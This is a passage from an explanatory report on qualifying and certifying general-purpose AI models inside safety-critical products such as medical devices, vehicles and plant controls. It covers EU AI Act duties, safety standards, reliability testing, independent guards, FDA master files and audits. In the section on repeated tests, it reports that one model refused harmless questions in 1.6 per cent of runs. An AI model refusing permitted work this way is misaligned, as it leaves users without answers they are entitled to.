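| Origin of the training data | To judge whether the data represent the product's users | General descriptions may not answer this, and details may be trade secrets |
| A fixed version | To keep its own test results valid | The provider eventually retires hosted versions |
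| Notice of changes | To retest the product in time | The provider may not know that the product exists |
| Logs of the model's activity | To investigate an incident | They may be on the computers of the provider or a cloud company |

Without this help, an integrator can still test the finished product and measure how often it is wrong, as Schnurr points out. But the tests may not show what triggers the errors. If the model provider knows, for example, that the model confuses units when a table has more than ten columns, one sentence saying so could save the integrator months of searching, or warn it about a fault that its own tests would never have revealed.

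Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of a model's security weaknesses would also help attackers. Schnurr suggests sorting information by sensitivity. Suppliers could publish general facts, share performance data under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party, as the FDA's proposed master file would allow. With the last option, the integrator would learn that somebody had checked the model but not what to design around. Schnurr also notes that Article 25(4) does not currently provide for disclosure to an authority instead of the integrator.

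### How a hosted model can change under an assessed product

When the model provider releases a new version, the earlier tests, and any warnings in the instructions that rely on them, may no longer describe the product that doctors are using. Suppose the treatment tool gives a wrong answer in 50 of 1,000 test cases, and a better model reduces that number to 30. The tool has improved on average, but 20 of those 30 errors could be in cases that the old version got right, and all 20 could concern children.

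The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when such a change counts as a substantial modification. This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. In Schnurr's hypothetical example, the seller of a high-risk hiring system replaces the general-purpose model inside it, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. Whether the system needs a new assessment depends largely on whether the first one anticipated such replacements.

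Integrators therefore have a reason to plan for new versions from the start. The maker of the treatment tool could describe in its first assessment which tests a new model must pass, and with what results, separately for children, older patients and other groups. A good plan would make updates faster and safer. A notified body should look closely at the limits the plan sets, because a vague plan would let the integrator put almost any model into the product without another outside check. The plan also works only if the integrator knows that the model has changed.

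When the model provider updates its model without telling anyone, it is difficult to say who has modified the system. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make the model provider responsible for the whole treatment tool after an update, which lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted. It seems more natural to treat the update as a change only to the model, and to keep the integrator responsible for the tool because it chose to depend on a service that could change. The contract should state this explicitly, since the Act does not specify it.

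An update to one company's product can also affect another company's product. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan that the original assessment covered, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, and the alarm system may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. Of the organisations involved, only the hospital can see both systems.

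Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. For a safety-critical product this would be worth the extra work, because several updates that each look harmless can together make a model very different from the version the assessors saw.

### Open weights and the missing counterparty

An integrator can avoid unannounced changes by downloading the model and keeping the file. It can then calculate a checksum (a short code that changes if any weight changes) and use it to prove years later that the product still contains the same model. It also has to keep the software and hardware that run the model unchanged, because compressing the weights or switching processors can alter some outputs.

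The drawback of this stability is that there may be nobody to ask. The company that published the model may not know who has downloaded it, so it may be unable to warn users individually when it discovers a fault. It may also be exempt from the Article 53 duty to supply documentation. The European Commission explains that the exemption applies to providers of freely licensed models if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information and do not charge for the model. The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier.

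Article 25(4) is stricter because it exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The maker of a high-risk product may therefore need a signed agreement with a company that gave its model away and has no interest in signing one. Since the duty falls on both sides, an integrator that goes ahead without an agreement may itself be in breach. It could look for a cloud company or specialist firm that distributes the same model and is willing to sign. Such a firm can promise support and security fixes, but it can't describe training data it hasn't seen.

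Neither form of supply is clearly safer. A hosted model suits a product if its maker can retest it quickly and the provider gives proper notice of changes. A downloaded model is usually better for a lift or a medical device that has to behave the same way for ten years, provided the integrator has the skill to find the model's faults without help.

### What reaches the operator and what comes back

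The hospital receives little beyond the instructions for use. For a high-risk system, these must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, known circumstances that can create risks, and the human oversight that the system needs. The hospital must follow them, monitor the system and tell the integrator about risks and serious incidents. The integrator can include only what it has learned about the model, so the instructions will lack any warning that the model provider never passed on.

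After an accident, information has to pass back up the chain. If a patient receives a dangerous dose on the tool's advice, investigators need the hospital's record of what the doctor did, the integrator's record of the question its software sent, and the model provider's log of which version answered. The integrator and the provider may not have kept theirs. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the integrator only has to keep the logs under its control, which usually don't include a hosted model's logs.

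The integrator must report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them. Schnurr finds no duty for suppliers to help with the investigation, except where Article 25(4) covers it, and therefore recommends that suppliers pass on information about incidents in other products that use the same AI model. This would be particularly valuable for general-purpose models, because a fault found in one company's treatment tool may also be in a competitor's. Schnurr also suggests a shared incident database, like those in aviation and cybersecurity.

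### Whether anyone audits the whole chain

Documents are more useful if somebody checks them against the finished product. Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system interact with each other and with their surroundings. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added documents from their own collection, but only 58 of the 4,259 documents they screened qualified.

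About two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed a method of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Healthcare was the most common field, with about a third of the documents. General-purpose, generative and multimodal systems together accounted for 29 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and over half did not clearly identify the auditor.

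Model providers and integrators rarely worked together to trace a risk through the supply chain. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed outside suppliers' involvement, while nearly three-quarters described internal audits. In one audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, reliance on outside partners for data and models limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

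The search covered only academic databases and is now two years old, so it is weak evidence of how many companies audit their products privately, but better evidence that no common auditing method existed. Lack of access seems to be a harder problem than the lack of a common method, because a method is of little use to auditors who cannot see the model's test results.

Davis and colleagues argue that such access is possible despite trade secrets. Medical-device regulators who take part in a joint international audit programme get full access to the systems they audit, and device makers already audit their suppliers under the quality standard ISO 13485. A treatment tool's maker with enough bargaining power could ask its model provider for the same right.

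## Why a general-purpose model is hard to qualify as a safety part

Even an integrator with full access to a model's documents and test results would have to show that the model is reliable enough for its task. Engineers already do this for parts whose makers did not know the final product, such as chips designed for many kinds of vehicle, or operating systems written for office computers and later used in medical devices. Functional safety standards have rules for such parts, so generality alone does not rule a model out. But the rules rely on precise specifications, lists of known faults or comparable past use, which general-purpose models mostly lack.

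### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part without a particular vehicle in mind, as a "safety element out of context". According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier assumes details such as the required reliability grade, time limits, interfaces and the protective measures elsewhere in the vehicle. The supplier derives safety requirements from the hazards it assumes, shows that the part meets them, and explains in a safety manual what the integrator must do.

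The integrator then compares the assumptions with the real vehicle. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* adds three steps for software: checking that the software's specification matches what the vehicle needs, verifying that it runs correctly on the vehicle's hardware, and testing it together with the other parts. In one of its safety manuals, the chipmaker Microchip tells integrators that they must fulfil every assumption of use. If an assumption does not fit, the process Renesas describes calls for analysing the consequences. For example, if a chip's maker assumes that the braking system will react within 50 milliseconds when the chip reports a memory error, the carmaker can measure whether it does.

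A model provider could also state assumptions about how its model will be used, and a usage policy that requires a qualified person to review the output already resembles one. But comparing specifications doesn't work for a model. A chip's specification defines what the chip does with each instruction, while nobody can define in advance which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The model provider therefore has no precise requirement to test against, and the integrator cannot tell from a document whether the model does what the vehicle needs.

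*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that nobody can properly assess the risks of general models without defining the conditions in which they will operate. It proposes borrowing a concept from automated driving, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions a system is designed for. For example, an integrator could limit its product to dry motorways in daylight. This makes testing much more manageable, but it does not define the right output for every scene on a dry motorway.

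### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires less of the supplier. It uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for software that was not developed for a medical device or that lacks adequate development records. The supplier assumes nothing about the device and may not know it exists. The device maker must specify what it needs from the software, review the known faults, work out what could happen if the software fails, and test the result.

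The amount of work needed to qualify software depends on the harm it could cause. According to MedDeviceGuide, class A software, which cannot injure anyone, needs little more than identification and a review of known faults, while class C software, which could kill or seriously injure someone, needs the most rigorous treatment. When the software changes, the device maker must assess the effects and verify the software again, even if the update came from the supplier.

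The review of known faults works well for conventional software. If an operating system's timer is known to overflow after 49 days, the device maker can schedule a monthly restart. A language model's errors rarely have such a clear trigger. They may depend on the wording of a question or the order of facts in a patient's record, so the provider can publish an error rate but not a list of faults to design around.

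Team Consulting's *Using Software of Unknown Provenance (SOUP) in medical devices* also warns that a device maker cannot classify its entire software subsystem as SOUP. UpDoc can meet this rule more easily because conventional software calculates the insulin dose. The rule is harder to meet for a treatment tool that sends a patient's record to a model and displays the reply, because the tool contains little software apart from the model.

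IEC 62304 gives device makers a reason to build protective measures outside the software. When they choose the software's safety class, they must assume that the software will fail, but they can take those measures into account.

### The three routes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety, offers three routes for qualifying existing software. The first is for software whose supplier followed the standard from the beginning, which lets engineers trace each part of the program to a requirement. Training a general-purpose model adjusts billions of weights together, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

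The second route is for software already proven in use. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) limits it to the two lowest of the four reliability grades. The integrator must document every combination of inputs, sequences and timing that will occur in the new product, and show that each occurred equally often in the earlier use, on identical hardware.

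A program that reads one temperature sensor with 200 possible values might meet these conditions. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts, so billions of chatbot conversations do not make it "proven in use" for a chemical plant. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) claims in its title that reliability depends on the user. If that is right, a model's record with one group of people may not carry over to another.

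The third route is to assess the software after its development. CASS (2024), a template for independent assessors, requires a specification as precise as that of any other safety software, and reviews and tests of all parts of the code. The assessor also needs evidence that functions the product does not use cannot interfere with safety. This evidence is particularly hard to produce for a general-purpose model, because a plant controller needs almost none of the model's abilities. An engineer can delete an unused function from a normal program, but a model's ability to write poems shares weights with its other abilities. Distilling the model into a smaller one may remove many unwanted abilities, but it does not supply the missing specification.

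A model that only writes control code is easier to qualify. IEC 61508 treats it as a development tool whose output becomes part of the running program. CASS still requires evidence that such a tool works as documented, but lets developers reduce the risk from its faults by checking its output or using a different tool for the same purpose. Engineers can then concentrate on the finished program.

### What the reliability grades measure

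IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For functions that work continuously or often, each level has a limit on dangerous failures per hour:

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed to show this by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

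Vehicle engineers use a similar scale from A to D, and the hardware target for D is below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

These numerical targets concern hardware failures, which occur at rates engineers can measure as components wear out and radiation disturbs memory chips. Software does not wear out, and Khlaaf explains that its failures are systematic, meaning they come from faults in the design and continue until somebody changes the design. The standards therefore base their software requirements on the development process, with stricter methods at higher levels. At level 4, for example, CASS calls for developers to specify the safety function in a formal, mathematical language.

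Software normally cannot qualify for a level on the basis of its error rate, so it would be misleading to say that a model fails level 3 because it answers 2 per cent of questions wrongly, or that a better model would pass at 0.01 per cent. The main exception is the proven-in-use route, where CASS requires a comparison with the numerical targets.

An integrator might still hope to make up for the missing development process with a very long test. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

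e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

A test must run for about 3 × 10⁷ hours, or 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If one occurs, the test must run for about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours in total.

A large fleet can shorten the wait for a carmaker, but a waterworks has no such fleet. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they reach 3 × 10⁷ hours in 300 days. The calculation holds only if the model and the driving conditions stay the same and somebody recognises every dangerous failure, including those an alert driver corrects. The carmaker would have to restart the count for each new version of the model, unless it could show that the earlier hours still apply.

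### What repeated tests show about current models

Most published tests report how often a model is right on a single try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, also measured whether it is right every time. The Google researchers wrote 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and made four versions of each. They ran 18 models six times on all 544 questions. From these runs, they calculated the probability that a model would get all four versions of a task right four times each, a total of 16 correct answers in a row:

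| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly, it would get all 16 right only about 70 per cent of the time. Its actual score is much higher because it fails the same few questions almost every time. These errors behave like systematic faults in ordinary software, so asking the model again or taking a majority vote over several answers would catch very few of them. The weaker models also make many errors that appear in some runs but not others.

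The results also cast doubt on engineers' usual method of testing, which is to divide the possible inputs into groups that should behave alike and test a few from each. Among the 12 best models, when a task caused any failures, usually only one of its four versions caused them. A model that passes three versions of a test can therefore still fail a fourth that looks equally easy.

These percentages don't show how often models fail in normal use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered only 90.8 per cent of the original versions correctly. The best models are therefore at least comparable to a person working alone, but a safety function often replaces something, such as a pressure switch, that is much more consistent than a person.

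About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, most often by misjudging a position, direction or path. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of tasks it got right on all 16 tries from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent for mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent for vision tasks. This is a problem for products that rely on cameras, especially as they may have no time for longer reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused to answer in 1.6 per cent of runs, although the questions were harmless.

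### What the new AI standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles, deals with this kind of error more directly. According to Sina's *ISO/PAS 8800道路车辆安全与人工智能认证* (2026), it covers safety-related systems in production vehicles other than mopeds and addresses three causes of dangerous behaviour. The first is random hardware failure, such as a damaged memory chip. The second is systematic failure, such as engineers loading the wrong training labels. The third is functional insufficiency, where everything works as designed but the model is not good enough, perhaps because it never learned to recognise an overturned lorry.

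The specification extends safety work to training data and monitoring after sale, and calls for the carmaker to make a safety case for the AI. This approach suits trained models much better than a code review does, but a carmaker that builds on a general-purpose model usually lacks the information it needs for the safety work on training data.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that defines the usage levels, also sorts AI into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I AI under existing functional safety standards. Class II AI does not fully fit those standards, but additional methods can give it the properties it needs. No known methods are sufficient for class III. A large language model that performs a safety function itself would probably be in class III today. The case for class II is stronger for a small driving model with fixed inputs.

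A new edition of IEC 61508 will build on these classes. The draft of Part 1 applies to class I and, together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II, according to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a page from the British standards body BSI. For class III, there is only a note that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a level 3 computer for AI even though the model running on it has no level. The draft of Part 3, described on BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* page, mentions classes II and III together but does not make clear whether the software requirements apply to them.

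The final vote on Part 1 of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, which still lists the new edition as in development. Genorma describes the AI changes as a clarification of scope with references to outside guidance, so integrators will have to look for the technical detail in TS 22440. The part of that specification with worked examples was still a committee draft in April, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

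### How much an independent guard can achieve

An integrator can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the safety function to an independent guard instead of the model. Suppose a model that controls a machine issues one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, and a guard misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the rate of dangerous commands that get through is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

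Two parts that would each be inadequate alone can thus reach a very low rate together. But the guard in this example already has to be highly reliable. IEC 61508 grades functions that act at most once a year by their probability of failing when needed, and one in 10,000 is the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

The result depends heavily on independence, since steam in a factory, for example, might blind both the model and the guard. If m is the rate of dangerous commands, g the share the guard normally misses, and b the share that coincides with a blinded guard, the combined rate is

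m × [b + (1 − b) × g].

| Situation | m per hour | b | g | Dangerous commands that get through, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent guard | 10⁻³ | 0 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% of dangerous commands also blind the guard | 10⁻³ | 1% | 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁵ |
| The same, with a guard ten times better | 10⁻³ | 1% | 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁵ |
| The same, with a model ten times better | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁶ |

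A shared weakness in only 1 per cent of cases makes the system about 100 times less safe, and a better guard of the same kind hardly helps. Giving the guard a different type of sensor helps more. The new edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*.

A second language model would be a poor guard for the same reason. In one of Kelly and colleagues' spatial tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three versions had only 11 failures combined. The models came from three competing companies, so a guard from a different provider could still share the first model's blind spots.

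The assumed rate of one dangerous command per 1,000 hours may also be optimistic. At the OPC UA experiment's accuracy of roughly 95 per cent, ten commands an hour would lead to about 500 wrong actions in 1,000 hours. If one in 100 of those is dangerous, that makes five dangerous actions. The dangerous share depends on the machine, so the integrator has to estimate it from a hazard analysis.

The guard is also hard to test. By the same statistical rule, showing that it misses fewer than one dangerous command in 10,000 requires it to catch about 30,000 in a row. At one per 1,000 hours, these would take 3 × 10⁷ hours to occur naturally, which is as long as testing the whole system. Engineers can instead create dangerous commands artificially and run 30,000 tests in a day. This works well for a guard with a few inputs, but it is less likely to reveal a shared weakness, because the engineers must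 first think of a situation that exposes it.

### What a proof can and cannot cover

A simple guard has another advantage, which is that engineers can prove things about it mathematically and have a computer check every step. Consider again the tank whose safety system cuts off the flow at 10 bar. Suppose the tank can withstand 12 bar, the sensor is accurate to 0.2 bar, the cut-off takes at most two seconds, and the pressure never rises faster than 0.5 bar per second. The highest possible pressure is then

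10 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 11.2 bar.

A machine-checked proof can show that the guard's program always triggers the cut-off in time to stay within this limit. The proof holds whatever command the model sends, because it assumes nothing about the model. It does assume that the sensor and valve work, so the hardware failure rates matter.

Proofs are also useful for the software around the model. If the model and the guard share a computer, CASS requires evidence that they cannot interfere with each other's memory or processor time. Engineers can prove this for suitable software. They can also prove that the machine goes into a safe state whenever the model's answer is late, missing or in the wrong format.

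There is no comparable proof that the model itself makes the right decision. Mathematicians can prove some properties of a neural network, for example that its output stays within a certain range. But proving that it never overlooks a pedestrian would require a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like, which more computing power or better proof software would not provide.

The guard can have the same gap. Khlaaf gives the example of a safety requirement that an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A proof can show that the guard applies this limit correctly to the distances and speeds it receives. But if a trained model estimates those distances from camera images, the car's safety still depends on a model that nobody has proved correct.

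Guards work best where engineers can express danger as a measurable limit and stopping is safe. A treatment tool often meets neither condition. Its maker can prove that it never recommends more than a maximum dose, but a lower dose can still be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. Blocking the recommendation may also leave the patient without a drug they need.

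## Proposals to certify the model, the product or the organisation

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose model makes the right decisions, so a regulator must choose what else to examine before people rely on the model. The regulator can assess the finished product, collect information about the model, approve the model for a field such as medicine, or audit the company that makes it. The last column of the table below shows who must answer to the regulator, though a court might divide the cost of an accident differently.

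| Design | Who applies | What the assessor examines | What approval permits | After an update | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product certificate | Integrator | The product as users will receive it | Sale for the stated purpose | The integrator checks the effect and may need a new assessment | Integrator |
| Model file | The model provider files, the integrator cites | Information about the model, read alongside the product application | Nothing by itself | Depends on the provider's promise to report changes | Integrator |
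| Model certificate for a field | Model provider | The model's performance on tasks in that field | Integrators may rely on the results within that field | A new version needs a new examination | The provider for the certified results, the integrator for the product |
| Audit of the organisation | Model provider or integrator | Management, internal controls and perhaps samples of work | Varies from nothing to lighter review or legal protection | Usually continues until the next audit | The audited company, unless the law protects it |

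### Certifying the finished product

EU product law and American device law both rely mainly on product certificates. Most AI devices that FDA has authorised went through the 510(k) route for finished devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices keeps this focus. In a passage that Innolitics quotes, it would have makers test the device that users will get, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

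Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that the integrator's instructions to the model, the documents the product looks up, its safeguards and its user interface can all affect how well a device performs. Suppose a model gives good advice 99 per cent of the time when it has the right patient record, but the surrounding software fetches an outdated record in 5 per cent of cases. If the advice is wrong whenever the record is outdated, the product is right only about 94 per cent of the time, and a test of the model alone would miss about five in six of the errors. The FDA also raises the possibility of testing the doctor and the software together, which makes sense for advice that a doctor has to check.

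Updates are harder to handle. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device can change because its maker revises it, because the model keeps evolving, or because another company updates the underlying model. The FDA is considering responses ranging from a note in the maker's quality records to a new authorisation before the change takes effect.

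American device makers can already ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), a plan includes a description of each change, the method for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its impact. Hall Render points out that changes to generative systems are difficult to specify so far ahead. A device maker can plan to add Spanish, for example, but it cannot describe in advance the changes its model provider will make.

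The device maker also has to notice that the model has changed. Covington reports that the FDA is asking which contract terms and technical controls would help. In 2024, Innolitics proposed running a fixed performance test every night. If a device normally gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong and one morning gets 70 wrong, something has probably changed. The test costs little to run and would catch most large changes, but it would miss a new fault that affects only patients with a rare condition, unless the test cases include such a patient.

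Under a product certificate, the integrator is responsible for the whole device, including the parts it cannot inspect. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying FDA to hold technology companies responsible, because the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a good argument for not leaving evaluation to hospitals, but it is less helpful for dividing the work between an integrator and its model provider, since each can evaluate things the other cannot.

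### A confidential file about the model

FDA's discussion paper suggests a way to get information from model providers without making them applicants. A provider could submit a "Foundation Model Device Master File" to FDA, which would keep it confidential. The provider could then authorise a device maker to cite the file in its application without needing to see it, and FDA's reviewers could read the two together.

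FDA already has a master file programme for devices and uses a similar arrangement for drugs. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, gives the example of a company that makes gel capsules. The company may not want to tell a drugmaker what is in the capsules, but FDA needs to know before it can assess a drug that uses them.

According to Hall Render and Innolitics, the file could contain:

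- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails
- results on health-related tests, including results for different groups of patients
- its built-in safeguards
- commitments to give notice of updates, and whether logs are available for audits

This covers much of what integrators struggle to get through contracts. It could also save work, because several device makers could cite the same file, and the FDA would not have to judge the same model from several incomplete descriptions.

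Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. This is the right approach, because a model that tends to confuse milligrams and micrograms may do little harm in a tool that drafts appointment letters but could kill someone in one that recommends doses.

When a provider discloses information only to an authority, the device maker may still not learn about a fault that it should design around. A reviewer who finds such a fault in the file could ask the device maker to run tests that would expose it, but the request might reveal some of what the provider wanted to keep secret.

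The file also has to describe the version of the model that the device uses. If it describes the June version of a hosted model and the device uses the September version, reviewers could approve the device using outdated information. A provider's commitment to give notice of updates is therefore at least as important as the test results, but FDA has not proposed any penalty for breaking it.

A more basic problem is that filing would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that model providers have "limited incentive to disclose". A provider that sells to every industry may earn little from medical devices. It would pay for preparing the file and would risk a leak, while device makers and patients would get most of the benefit.

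Innolitics believes that such openness could help a provider stand out, because its customers would get through FDA review more easily. That may persuade a smaller provider that wants medical customers, but is less likely to sway a market leader, since device makers want its model anyway.

FDA could strengthen the incentive to file by requiring more testing of devices whose model has no file. Device makers would then have a reason to prefer providers that file, even if filing stayed voluntary. Mandatory filing would produce more information, but some providers might respond by banning medical use in their terms of service. Either approach could require new legal powers, and FDA deliberately leaves that question open.

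The idea could also work for some open-weight models. Hall Render notes that platform providers could file as well as model developers, so a cloud company that hosts an open model might submit its own test results even if the original developer had no interest in filing.

### What companies and doctors told FDA

The consultation on FDA's paper closed on 19 October 2026. It drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

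*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, draws on the views of device makers, model providers and healthcare systems. The Chamber supports rating devices by how independently they operate and the consequences of an error, but does not want these ratings to become a new classification system. It warns that if a small difference in rating leads to much heavier requirements, companies will design products around the boundaries. It also wants FDA to develop its tests with industry and standards bodies, and to test specific clinical tasks instead of a general "competency".

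Device makers had opposed extra requirements before the paper came out. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, their American trade group, argued that FDA already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its procedures for generative AI. In comments on monitoring AI devices after sale, AdvaMed also warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", according to MedTech Dive. The technology trade group CTA asked FDA to check first whether existing rules were enough.

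Individual companies were more positive. The chief executive of UpDoc, which makes the insulin system with a conversational front end, praised FDA's paper and said that if the agency did not lead, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a reaction to bad actors. The chief executive of Aidoc, which develops AI for radiology, called specific guidance helpful but not critical. Established companies that have been through FDA reviews can probably cope with unclear rules more easily than new ones.

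Most of these comments are about what device makers would have to do. The master file could reduce that work by having model providers do more, so the two groups' interests partly conflict. A federation with both as members is likely to prefer a voluntary file to a mandatory one.

### Licensing a model for a field of use

A model certificate would go further than a file, because somebody would examine the model and decide which uses it is good enough for. For example, it might cover questions from doctors about adults with diabetes, in English, with access to laboratory results, but exclude children and direct advice to patients. An integrator working within those limits could cite the examination and concentrate on testing its own product.

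In medicine, the idea comes partly from how doctors qualify. Innolitics reports that FDA's paper cites a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026, as well as related work by Patel and Blumenthal and by Freyer and colleagues. According to Lenz, doctors go through training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation, with public reporting on their performance. FDA adopts several of these stages but would apply them to a finished device, not license the AI model.

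The comparison is attractive because examiners cannot test a doctor on every possible patient either. They test a sample of knowledge and skills, watch the doctor work under supervision, and then allow more independence. Innolitics also sees an advantage in shared tests, which would let reviewers compare devices directly instead of relying on each company's own test.

But an examination is better evidence of a doctor's competence than of a model's. A doctor who can manage kidney failure can almost certainly also read a simple table, so examiners rarely need to check. A model may solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one that looks much like others it has passed, so examiners need to test its simpler skills too. The Chamber of Commerce similarly warns against implying that a system has "human-like or generalized competence". The examination questions may also have been in the model's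 training data. An independent body could address this by keeping some questions secret, a role FDA is considering for third parties.

A blind spot in a licensed model can also affect far more people than a doctor's, because it can reach patients in every hospital that uses a product based on that model. A licensing body can suspend a single doctor without disrupting the health system, but it might be reluctant to suspend a widely used model because that could disable hundreds of products on the same day.

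In the United States, it is also unclear who would issue the licence, because states license doctors while the FDA authorises devices. Utah's prescribing pilots are the closest existing example, since they limit what the AI may prescribe and begin with close supervision. However, Utah's agreements are with the companies that offer the service, and each covers a complete service, so they do not license the underlying model.

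*Safe before sale* (2024), a discussion paper on applying the FDA's methods to foundation models, argues that an assessment must consider where people will use a system, how competent they are, and whether they can choose not to use it. Whoever certifies a model can only make assumptions about these things, and the integrator would have to check those assumptions against its product, as carmakers do with chips.

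A narrower kind of certificate seems more practical. An independent laboratory could test one fixed version of a model and certify specific results, such as how accurately it converts drug units or how often it ignores an instruction to defer to a doctor. The model provider would answer for the accuracy of the certified results, and the integrator for their relevance to its product. FDA already has two programmes that could serve as examples, according to Wilson Sonsini. One accredits testing laboratories, and the other qualifies tools that companies can use to develop and evaluate devices.

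### Auditing the company

A regulator can also assess a company's working methods instead of its products. This suits products that change often, because good working methods may last longer than any version of a model. The FDA tried this approach between 2017 and 2022 in a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Roche. It planned to appraise a company's engineering practices first and then review its individual software products less closely. In 2022 the FDA concluded that it could not introduce such a system under existing law.

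California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, would have let private organisations issue certificates to AI developers. The state's attorney general would have approved organisations with a credible plan for auditing developers and reducing risks. The plan also had to set out which updates would require a new certificate. A developer with a certificate would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

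The original bill covered AI applications as well as models, so an integrator could have sought a certificate for a treatment tool even if the underlying model had none. This is an important strength for safety-critical uses. The bill's weakness is that a model provider could have obtained legal protection based on an assessment of risks that have little to do with a particular product. For example, auditors might establish that a provider takes good precautions against cyberattacks and biological weapons without checking how its model handles insulin doses.

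Outside audits are now part of a federal initiative. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The agreement follows the White House accord of 29 September, a set of voluntary commitments. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will have to check.

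As announced, these audits would cover downstream uses only indirectly. The six companies include some of the most important model providers, but most makers of cars, medical devices and industrial controls have not made the same commitment. An auditor who examines OpenAI's internal controls will not see how a device company uses an OpenAI model unless the audit includes customers.

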